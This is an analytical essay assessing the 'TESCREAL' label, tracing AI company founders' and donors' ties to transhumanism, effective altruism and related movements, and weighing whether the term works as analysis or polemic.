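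### The company leaders

Altman has expressed both hope and fear about AI. In 2015 he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and joked that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". He argued in his 2017 essay "The Merge" that merging with machines was probably our best case, and he later paid $10,000 to join the waiting list of a company that hoped to preserve brains for uploading. The essay and the payment make him a fairly clear transhumanist. He also called effective altruism a deeply flawed movement, months before directors with ties to it helped to dismiss him briefly in November 2023.

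Amodei denies belonging to effective altruism, but he has close ties to one of its leaders, Holden Karnofsky. The Standard's *Effective Altruism* notes that Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, was once Amodei's roommate and is now married to his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) quotes her as saying of effective altruism, "I don't identify with that terminology". The family's denials may be partly tactical, since the movement's reputation fell sharply after FTX collapsed. They could also be accurate, because someone can have friends in a movement without joining it.

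Amodei's January 2026 essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", is better evidence of his beliefs than his social connections are. It covers five kinds of danger: AI systems that turn against people, terrorists with biological weapons, governments or companies that use AI to seize power, mass unemployment, and the side effects of very rapid change. The last group includes radical changes to human biology and mind uploading. He thinks uploading might one day help people escape physical limits, but the risks worry him. He lists these changes as dangers, which suggests that a posthuman civilisation is not his overriding goal. He shares some of transhumanism's aims, though, because he hopes AI will cure most diseases and greatly lengthen life.

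Hassabis and Legg founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman in 2010. Legg had the closer connection to the movements. He had worked for Goertzel, based his forecast of human-level AI in the late 2020s partly on Kurzweil's work, and said on LessWrong in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century. Hassabis came from video game design and neuroscience, and has endorsed none of the seven movements by name. But in 2025 he told *Wired* that if all went well, people would start colonising the galaxy around 2030, which is a bolder claim than any in *The Precipice*.

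### The donors

Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are effective altruism's largest donors. By late 2024 they had given more than $1 billion through Open Philanthropy to causes linked to the movement, according to New Humanist. But in 2024 their foundation withdrew from several areas. Habryka, whose organisation lost funding as a result, said these included digital minds and the rationalist community, which are two of the things most central to Torres's description of the bundle.

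Yáñez-Richards (2026), in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA*, names Tallinn as another of the movement's patrons. Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, read Yudkowsky's essays in 2009 and was persuaded by them. He has since funded research on existential risk and invested in companies that he believes may cause a catastrophe, hoping to influence them. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

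| | Endorsed, in whole or part | Funded | Rejected or disclaimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | Transhumanism; the forecast of a singularity; longtermism in 2022 | Future of Life Institute | – |
| Thiel | Transhumanism, with Christian reservations | Singularity Institute | Effective altruism; rationalist warnings about AI |
| Andreessen | Effective accelerationism, a relative of extropianism | – | The idea of existential risk |
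| Altman | Transhumanism; the forecast of a singularity | – | Effective altruism |
| Amodei | Some transhumanist aims | – | Membership of effective altruism |
| Hassabis | Space settlement, but no movement by name | – | – |
| Legg | The forecast of a singularity | – | – |
| Moskovitz | Effective altruism | Effective altruism; longtermist and, until 2024, rationalist projects | – |
| Tallinn | Rationalist arguments about AI | Singularity Institute; Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk; Future of Life Institute | – |

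A dash means that the table records no position or gift. Nobody in the table has endorsed four of the seven movements, the minimum under the first of Torres's 2023 definitions. The looser definition, which requires links to more than one movement, would cover most of the people listed. Of these people, Musk, Thiel and Altman have spoken most warmly about changing the human species, but Tallinn, Moskovitz and Amodei have the closest ties to existential-risk research.

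### Why they founded the companies

Hassabis and Legg met at University College London, where both studied the brain in order to build intelligent machines. Few investors would fund that goal in 2010, but Yudkowsky introduced the two men to Thiel. Hassabis had been interested in AI since his teens, so the movement probably wasn't the source of his ambition, but it led him to an investor who took it seriously. In 2023, Altman credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind get funded, interesting many people in AGI and influencing the decision to start OpenAI.

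OpenAI began in 2015 in response to Google, which had bought DeepMind the year before. In an email to Musk that May, Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that somebody other than Google should develop it first. In the December interview that Huxiu translated, Musk attributes OpenAI's founding to his falling-out with Google co-founder Larry Page. He says Page called him a "speciesist" for putting human beings ahead of machines. If Musk's account is right, Page was the one who welcomed digital successors, and Musk helped found OpenAI because he objected.

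Private messages are evidence that fear of a rival was a motive. In 2017 OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Musk that both of them were worried about Hassabis creating an AGI dictatorship. Sutskever had also turned down a larger offer from Google to join OpenAI, so money can't have been his main reason for joining. Greg Brockman thought more about money. In a 2017 diary entry made public in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he asked himself what would get him to a billion dollars.

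Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021 because they disagreed about its direction and about safety. Their first funding came largely from people close to effective altruism. Tallinn led a $124 million investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, supplied about $500 million of a $580 million round. His contribution was about 71% of the $704 million the company raised in its first two rounds. Google and Amazon invested billions from 2023 onwards for ordinary commercial reasons.

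Effective altruist money also went to OpenAI. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, mentions a reported $30 million from Open Philanthropy in 2017. Karnofsky joined the board as part of the deal because he wanted some influence over how the company handled safety.

Musk still gives the reason that Altman gave in 2015. According to Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), another translated interview, Musk told the biographer Walter Isaacson in October 2026 that no individual could stop the race, so he had to choose between watching and taking part. He assumes that somebody will build superintelligence anyway and that it will go better if he is involved. Neither assumption is about posthumans, and every competitor can make the second one about their own involvement.

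The movements contributed most to the first premise. In 2015 most AI researchers would have found it odd to plan for superintelligence, but Musk and Altman had both recently read and recommended Bostrom's book on the subject. Gebru and Torres are therefore right that these ideas helped start the race. The records fit motives of fear and rivalry better than a plan for a posthuman utopia, although Altman and Hassabis clearly had great hopes too.

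Torres's claim that profit became a significant motive only after ChatGPT appeared in 2022 doesn't fit the record. Google reportedly paid about £400 million for DeepMind in 2014. OpenAI set up a profit-making arm in 2019, partly because it couldn't raise enough in donations to pay for computers. It let its first investors earn up to 100 times what they put in. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that year.

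### Meta and the Chinese laboratories

Torres says every major company in the AI race emerged directly from the TESCREAL movement. This is nearly true for DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. It also holds for xAI, which Musk founded in 2023, if we count Musk as a member of the movement.

Meta doesn't fit the TESCREAL label. Facebook, as the company was then called, tried to buy DeepMind in 2013, failed, and then hired Yann LeCun to start its own AI laboratory. LeCun had worked on neural networks since the 1980s and has spent years mocking the fear that AI will wipe out humanity. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would build "personal superintelligence" and offered researchers from OpenAI and other rivals enormous sums to help. The word "superintelligence" came from the movements' vocabulary, and some of his staff came from companies the movements had influenced, but Meta began as a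 website for students. Moskovitz's role as a co-founder isn't evidence about Meta's AI research, since he left in 2008.

The TESCREAL label fits the Chinese laboratories even less well. Liang Wenfeng, a hedge fund manager, founded DeepSeek in 2023 with the explicit goal of building AGI. He told a Chinese technology outlet that his main motive was curiosity, and that he wanted to test ideas such as whether human thought consists largely of language. Researchers from Tsinghua University started Zhipu in 2019. Eddie Wu, chief executive of the online retailer Alibaba, named superintelligence as the company's ultimate goal in 2025. No public evidence ties any of these people or companies to the seven movements in the label.

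Torres could reply that these companies are chasing OpenAI, which is partly true, because the success of ChatGPT persuaded many executives that AGI was worth pursuing. But a company can copy a rival without sharing its beliefs, so the race no longer depends on those beliefs. Even the start of the race owed a lot to other work, such as the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, which Google researchers developed in 2017 while trying to improve machine translation.

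### Using Musk to describe academics

A writer who calls all these people TESCREALists can easily attribute one person's views to another without noticing. Suppose Musk says that humanity may be a bootloader for digital superintelligence, and a philosopher who writes about extinction shares the label with him. The shared label doesn't show that the philosopher agrees with Musk, so the writer would need other evidence to make that claim.

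Maréchal's 2026 Tech Policy Press essay, *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, adopts Gebru and Torres's term TESCREAL and calls the believers a "cult". Maréchal writes that they think future AI systems may be morally equivalent to people because the systems "will contain" what Musk calls "the light of consciousness". In that sentence she links to a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a chapter by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and a 2023 report on consciousness by Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and 17 others, including Bengio.

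The report took several scientific theories of consciousness, worked out what each would require of a machine, and checked existing systems against the resulting list. It concluded that no current system was a strong candidate for consciousness, but found no obvious technical barrier to building one that met the requirements. It didn't predict that AI systems will be conscious. Bostrom and Yudkowsky also make a conditional claim, arguing that if two beings have the same abilities and experiences, it makes no moral difference that one is made of silicon.

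Maréchal then says that "believers" expect to upload their minds and will go to extraordinary lengths to do so. She turns next to Musk's record on hate speech, elections and foreign aid. By this point she has grouped neuroscientists who compared theories of consciousness with a billionaire who cut aid programmes. Her main subject is the power of very rich men, and much of what she says about them could be true. But a reader who follows the links will conclude that the neuroscientists want what Musk wants.

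She could have avoided this by naming who believes what. Readers can check the claims "Musk expects machines to carry the light of consciousness" and "Butlin and Long think that conscious machines may be possible". Stated separately, these claims give no reason to expect the three men to agree about anything else.

### The Trump administration and effective altruism

In 2026 officials in Washington made the same mistake in the opposite direction by using the views of some effective altruists to discredit an executive. On 27 February the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused Anthropic of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" while trying to strong-arm the military. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Department of War* reproduces his text. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.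 Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) records that he was also directing his department to designate the company a supply chain risk.

The attacks widened in September, after Amodei called for companies to slow down. The Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and a senior official, Emil Michael, called the ideology behind AI safety "pretty dystopian". Then a memo circulated in the White House, written by a Trump political adviser who doesn't work there. According to Curi and Caputo, it accused effective altruists of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". The memo named Amodei as one of the people who built the movement's network, but didn't directly link him to any view about shrimp.

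The memo's complaint about foreigners is accurate in one respect, since effective altruists do think that a child's life matters equally in Malawi and in Ohio. The rest combines opinions that different members of the movement hold. Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, conceded in Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough" for people to misinterpret them.

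Gebru and Torres describe much the same network as the administration does, but they say it is driving AI forward, while the administration says it is holding AI back. Both claims have some evidence behind them, because the same circle of donors helped finance OpenAI and Anthropic and also paid for much of the research that critics of those companies now cite.

Fear of AI does not show that someone is an effective altruist. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a poll in which 63% of Americans thought that AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and hardly any of them can be effective altruists.

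### What donors can change

Donors can still influence a field by choosing whom to fund, whatever its members believe. Thorstad told New Humanist that there had been "very deliberate field building within academia", with money for research centres at Oxford, Cambridge, Harvard and elsewhere. He said philosophy was an easy target because few other donors were interested in it.

For example, Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015. The institute invited proposals for research on making AI safe, received nearly 300 and chose 37 for the first grants. The winners already had their ideas, so Musk didn't have to persuade them of anything.

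Such gifts can change a field's priorities, but they don't show what any researcher believes. Thorstad, for example, was affiliated with Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which longtermist donors helped fund, and he became one of the best-known critics of longtermism. Other people may well keep quiet to please a funder, but a critic would have to show that this happened in a particular case.

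The collapse of FTX in November 2022 could show how much the money mattered. Bankman-Fried's charitable fund had promised grants to many people working on pandemics and AI, and some of them lost their funding overnight. The fund published a list of its grants, so somebody could trace the recipients and ask what they did next. If most soon left for unrelated subjects, the field depended on its donors, but if most looked for other money and carried on, they had their own reasons for doing the work.

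## Whether the label works as analysis or as polemic

Careless uses of TESCREAL, such as attributing Musk's hopes to neuroscientists, don't show that the concept is a bad one. Historians still need the word "fascist" even though people misuse it every day. Whether TESCREAL is a good concept depends on what a careful writer can do with it.

### What a grouping term has to do

In 1874 the critic Louis Leroy mocked Claude Monet and his friends as "Impressionists". The insult survived because it was useful. It roughly describes artists who painted modern life quickly, often outdoors, in visible strokes of bright colour, which excludes most French painters of the 1870s. Someone who hears that an unseen picture is Impressionist, and not just French, can guess that it is fairly small and doesn't show a scene from Roman history. Art historians would have dropped the word if the group's pictures had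 been no more alike than anyone else's.

It is reasonable to hold any term for a group of people to the same standards, whoever invented it. The term needs a membership rule that excludes some people. Membership should predict something that a simpler term does not, and some possible finding should count against using the term.

### Labels that their targets reject

Few people now call themselves neoliberals, although a group of liberal thinkers adopted the word in Paris in 1938 and Milton Friedman used it approvingly in 1951. Since the 1980s, its users have mainly been critics of free markets. The political scientists Taylor Boas and Jordan Gans-Morse examined 148 journal articles from 1990 to 2004 and found that most did not define the term.

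The word "neoliberalism" becomes useful once someone specifies which policies it covers. In 2016 three economists at the International Monetary Fund, which critics often call neoliberal, published "Neoliberalism: Oversold?" They used the word for a set of policies that included deregulation, opening markets to foreign competition, privatisation and limits on government borrowing. They credited growing trade with lifting millions of people out of poverty, but found that free movement of capital and cuts to deficits had increased inequality, while the benefits for growth were hard to detect. These results did not depend on whether any government liked the label.

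Whether people in Silicon Valley accept or reject the TESCREAL label doesn't establish whether it is accurate. In *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, Torres suggests that one reason they dislike the term is that using it amounts to citing Gebru and Torres, whom many of them regard as polemical and "woke". In 2023, as Torres noted in Truthdig, Andreessen's Twitter profile read "cyberpunk activist; embracer of variance; TESCREAList". He later deleted "TESCREAList", presumably without changing his beliefs.

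The TESCREAL label is harder to apply than neoliberalism, though. Anyone can check whether a government sold its railways, but whether the TESCREAL label fits people depends on what they hope will happen to humanity, and many of them have never said.

### Torres's rule for membership

Torres now counts people as TESCREALists only if they think we ought to create a posthuman species. This is much better than counting anyone with links to two of the seven movements. The new rule would clearly include only four of the twelve existential-risk researchers compared earlier.

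Elsewhere in the same post, Torres states the rule differently, saying that people are TESCREALists insofar as they endorse this goal and hope to reach it by creating a godlike AI. Someone who wants gene therapy to produce superhumans and wants governments to ban superintelligence would be a TESCREAList under one version but not the other.

Torres writes that all TESCREALists share "more or less the exact same vision of the future". But if wanting posthumans is a requirement for being a TESCREAList, then TESCREALists' agreement on that point follows from the definition and is not a finding about them. It would still be an open question how many people meet the requirement.

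Torres answers that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist, and that many don't use the word because the belief is too ordinary to mention, just as Torres has never publicly announced that the Earth is round. A LessWrong reader of *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?* guessed that transhumanists make up 5–10% of adults in Silicon Valley and under 20% of employees at technology companies. Neither cited a survey, but a survey could test Torres's comparison. Engineers who have never mentioned the shape of the Earth will still say that it is round if asked. If transhumanism is equally ordinary, nearly all of them should also agree that we ought to create a posthuman species. Their answers could count against the claim, provided that Torres takes denials at face value.

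### What the acronym adds to "transhumanist"

Readers also asked why Torres doesn't use an existing word. One proposed "posthumanist", and Torres replied that academics already use it for something quite different. Another reader pointed out that "transhumanist" doesn't have this problem.

Torres's best answer is that the acronym also records where the belief came from. If that helps us understand living people, those who got the belief from the seven movements should differ from those who got it elsewhere. Suppose that 100 engineers want a posthuman future, and that 60 got the idea from the movements and 40 from science fiction. Suppose also that 45 of the 60 would take a job speeding up AGI. If 30 of the 40 would take it too, the share is 75% in both groups, and "transhumanist" is as informative as "TESCREAList". If only 10 of the 40 would, the share is 25%, and knowing where the engineers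 got the belief helps predict who would take the job. Nobody appears to have made this comparison.

Torres also defends the acronym on historical grounds, arguing that an exhaustive explanation of the race to superintelligence must mention all seven ideologies, and challenges critics such as the philosopher Seth Lazar to explain the race without them. But an exhaustive explanation includes even minor causes. An exhaustive explanation of the First World War would mention the driver who took a wrong turning in Sarajevo. Even by that standard, a history of the race may not need to mention cosmism. Goertzel belongs in it because he employed Legg and popularised the term AGI, but he had done both before he published his cosmist manifesto in 2010, the year Legg co-founded DeepMind.

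To show how little the differences between the movements matter, Torres imagines a wall map of ideologies, six feet by four. From across the room, the seven movements seem to occupy one spot, with Gebru and Torres more than five feet away. But the distances depend on which beliefs are being compared. Yudkowsky is close to Verdon, the founder of effective accelerationism, on posthumans and space, but close to Torres on whether companies should stop building superintelligence now. A legislator drafting a moratorium needs to know who supports a halt, and the label "TESCREAList" groups Yudkowsky with people who oppose one.

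### The accusation in the word

Torres concedes that it "isn't entirely inaccurate" to call TESCREAL a term of abuse. Gebru and Torres introduced the label for people they see as "deeply problematic (racist, sexist, etc.) and dangerous".

A word can condemn people and still describe them correctly. "Quack" is an insult, but it means someone who sells treatments that don't work, and a pharmacologist can test for that very fault. Torres's rule tests whether someone wants posthumans, while much of the accusation concerns racism and sexism. A LessWrong reader complained about this mismatch, noting that the post documents the hopes extensively but cites nothing for the graver charges. The 2024 paper does quote offensive statements, but only by particular people.

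Torres calls transhumanism "eugenics on steroids" because the old eugenicists wanted to perfect the species and transhumanists want to surpass it. That is a fair description if "eugenics" means any attempt to improve human biology. But it doesn't show that transhumanists rank races or would sterilise anybody, which are the associations that make the word so damaging.

### The charge of conspiracy

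In their 2023 article, Hughes and Sennesh accuse critics of imagining a toxic bundle of ideas that a cabal of Silicon Valley elites promotes. They call this a "style of conspiracy analysis" and say it always misleads. They also quote the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who says the label lets people "thingify complex constellations of ideas" and then attack the whole group for one member's opinions.

Torres calls the suggestion that TESCREAL is a conspiracy theory "risible", arguing that it is a descriptive claim about which ideologies produced Silicon Valley's worldview. This defence is right for the 2024 paper. Conspiracy theories allege secret coordination, whereas Gebru and Torres rely heavily on published essays and known donations, and ideas can spread through books to people who never meet. Torres also wrote a post titled "What If TESCREAL Is a Conspiracy?" and cites it in the guide for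 journalists as evidence of AI company leaders' ties to the movement. Those ties are evidence of influence, but proving a plot would also require showing that the people involved had agreed on one.

Some writers who use the label allege a plot. Morris, in *What is TESCREALism?*, describes "a conspiracy of tech elites to subvert capital markets", on the grounds that Bankman-Fried stole money and gave it to Anthropic. A jury did convict Bankman-Fried of conspiracy at FTX, but the people who pleaded guilty in the case were his colleagues, and the bankruptcy estate later sold the Anthropic shares to help repay creditors. The conspiracy was within one company, not among the leaders of an industry. Torres has recently moved a little closer to this kind of argument, suspecting a coordinated effort behind the publicity for a researcher's resignation from Anthropic.

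The blogger's complaint is harder to answer because the seven movements have no common leader, budget or list of members. An effective altruist who objects to Musk therefore has no shared organization to leave. A phrase like "the TESCREAL movement wants" obscures this by implying that everyone in the movements wants the same thing. Gebru usually refers to "the TESCREAL ideologies", in the plural, which mostly avoids the problem.

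### Brennan's and McLauchlan's verdicts

Brennan, whose essay appeared in *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, gives the label more credit. People can easily come across Yudkowsky's or Andreessen's writing without knowing anything about transhumanism, and Brennan thinks the concept can help confused outsiders understand what the two take for granted. But Brennan thinks it is a mistake to assume that everyone who joins a conversation believes its premises.

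People often accept a few of these premises and reject the rest. Brennan describes some who work to prevent engineered pandemics and give a fifth of their salaries to buy malaria nets, and others who worry about AI but deny that a larger, worse-off population can be better than a smaller, happier one. Rationalists and effective altruists call this "getting off the crazy train", and Brennan admits that they struggle to explain why they get off where they do.

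Torres replies that Brennan misunderstands the acronym, and that Gebru and Torres have always said the movements are distinct. But Brennan mainly objects to what Torres infers about people's conduct. Torres asks what someone protecting a future paradise would refuse to do. The question implies a prediction that believers will be unusually willing to harm people for the sake of the future, which is a much stronger claim than calling them transhumanists.

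Brennan finds little evidence that effective altruists are willing to harm people for a greater good. The effective altruist careers organisation 80,000 Hours has consistently advised against harmful jobs. Torres cites thought experiments, such as whether to torture one person to spare an unimaginable number of people a speck of dust in the eye. Brennan answers that such cases are common in ethics seminars and that nobody could act on this one.

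However, Brennan is too quick to treat Bankman-Fried as the kind of wrongdoer that any large movement contains. Caroline Ellison, Bankman-Fried's former colleague, testified that he was a utilitarian who thought rules against lying and stealing didn't fit that outlook. He is the best case for Torres's prediction, but one case can't establish a rate. A fair test would compare founders of cryptocurrency companies who were effective altruists with those who weren't, since fraud was not rare among the latter.

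The New Zealand political writer Danyl McLauchlan took a more relaxed view on Radio New Zealand. He reported that some people under the label do want to engineer superhumans, while effective altruists, who generally want to help the poor, are astounded to find themselves described as part of a malevolent eugenics conspiracy. He still found the term useful. The abbreviation suits Bostrom, who has ties to most of the seven movements, but readers who unpack it will credit Tallinn with several beliefs he may not hold.

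### Becker's description of the same people

In *More Everything Forever* (2025), Adam Becker, a science writer with a doctorate in astrophysics, criticises many of the same people, including Yudkowsky, Kurzweil, MacAskill, Musk and Andreessen. He calls their outlook the "ideology of technological salvation". On this view, technology will solve every problem, growth will never have to end, and humanity will escape its limits, including death, by expanding into space.

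Torres says that Becker wrote his description before coming across Torres's work with Gebru, and infers that Becker independently reached the same obvious conclusion. This is decent evidence that the outlook exists, but it supports the acronym less, since Becker could describe the outlook without it. Becker also attributes the ideology to "many" investors and executives, whereas Torres says nearly everyone.

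Becker's term names a set of claims, so he can argue against the claims directly. For example, he argues that growth in energy use can't continue forever, even with the resources of space. Humanity uses about 2 × 10^13 watts, and the Sun gives off about 4 × 10^26, which is 2 × 10^13 times as much. At 3% growth a year, we would need the Sun's entire output after

ln(2 × 10^13) ÷ ln(1.03) ≈ 1,040 years.

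Anyone who expects such growth to last has to answer this, whatever their movement or intellectual ancestry. But Becker's approach explains less about how the ideas reached the AI companies, and Gebru and Torres's history is most useful on that question.

Torres lists other names for what they consider roughly the same phenomenon, including Douglas Rushkoff's "The Mindset", Anita Say Chan's "techno-eugenics" and Richard Hanania's "Tech Right", and calls the last a synonym for TESCREAL. It plainly isn't, because TESCREAL includes effective altruists, who are overwhelmingly on the left, and a conservative investor with no interest in posthumans could belong to the Tech Right without being a TESCREAList. If the two words seem interchangeable to Torres, the rule about posthumans has little effect on whom Torres counts as a TESCREAList.

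### Whom writers call TESCREALists

The label has spread widely since 2023. Torres reported in November 2026 that zines about the TESCREAL worldview were appearing in Seattle. The pieces below offer quite different evidence.

| Piece | Whom it connects with TESCREAL | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Torres, 2 November 2026 | Bostrom, Soares, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, and Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic | Torres's ten years in the movement and acquaintance with many of its leading figures |
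| Torres, 9 November 2026 | Amodei | A newspaper profile describing his reading and his involvement in effective altruism and rationalism |
| Heusser, October 2026 | Amodei | The contrast between his warnings and his company's conduct |
| The Nerd Reich | "Tech billionaires" | Beliefs about AI gods and digital immortality |

The evidence about Amodei shows how easily writers forget the membership rule. The profile establishes that Kurzweil and Yudkowsky influenced him, but not that he thinks we ought to create posthumans. Torres, who was at first horrified by Kurzweil's book, knows that people can read it without agreeing with it. In a guide for journalists, Torres adds that Amodei expects superintelligence to make mind uploading possible within a few years. But expecting uploading doesn't mean wanting it, and Amodei lists it among the dangers. He may still qualify, but neither the profile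 nor the guide establishes that he does.

Heusser (2026) begins *Let's get real about TESCREAL* by asking why Amodei kept raising money to build AI after putting the chance of disaster from it at 25%, and why his company opened a biology laboratory after he had warned about biological weapons. Heusser also says that Anthropic raised $380 billion, but that was its valuation, and it raised $30 billion. Amodei's behavior does need explaining, but a belief in posthumans explains it poorly. Someone would act the same way if he expected others to build a dangerous technology anyway and trusted himself more than them, or if he simply wanted the money.

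*Silicon Valley's Scary New Religion*, The Nerd Reich's introduction to a podcast episode with Torres, warns that tech billionaires are building a "scary new cult religion". It attributes the religion to billionaires in general, so a reader can't check whether any particular one believes in it.

Torres makes a much stronger case in *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, which quotes Yudkowsky as saying that if sacrificing all of humanity were the only reliable way to get godlike beings who cared about each other and had fun, "I would ultimately make that trade-off". This is his own statement about what he values, and it is directly relevant to the rule, although the case is hypothetical and he believes that building superintelligence now would not produce such beings. A writer who had a similar quotation for each person on a list would be using the label as analysis.

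### The anti-TESCREAL institute

In October 2026, Torres (2026) announced in *Humor and Dread* that they were talking with about 15 academics and activists about founding an "anti-TESCREAL institute", which still had no name three weeks later. The group had a little starting money and wanted to expand rapidly. The institute might also publish Torres's book on the movement, which has been more or less finished since April but can't be published by Bloomsbury until spring 2028. In 2025, Torres had told Midlane that the purpose of their podcast was "To destroy the TESCREAL movement!", but then called that a bit too grandiose.

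Campaigners' purpose explains why they look for evidence, but not whether their claims are true. Thomas Clarkson collected shackles and interviewed sailors because he wanted to abolish the slave trade, and his evidence was good because other people could examine it. American temperance campaigners in the late nineteenth century, however, got schoolbooks to exaggerate the effects of alcohol, and scientists who checked the claims objected.

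An organisation's purpose affects which mistakes it is likely to make. An institute that raises money to oppose a movement has an incentive to make the movement look large, while organisations that depend on effective altruist donors have the opposite incentive. An institute that publishes its founder's book may also ask fewer awkward questions than an outside publisher. The new institute could guard against its own incentives by settling on a definition before it examines anyone, then publishing the names of prominent people who do not fit it.
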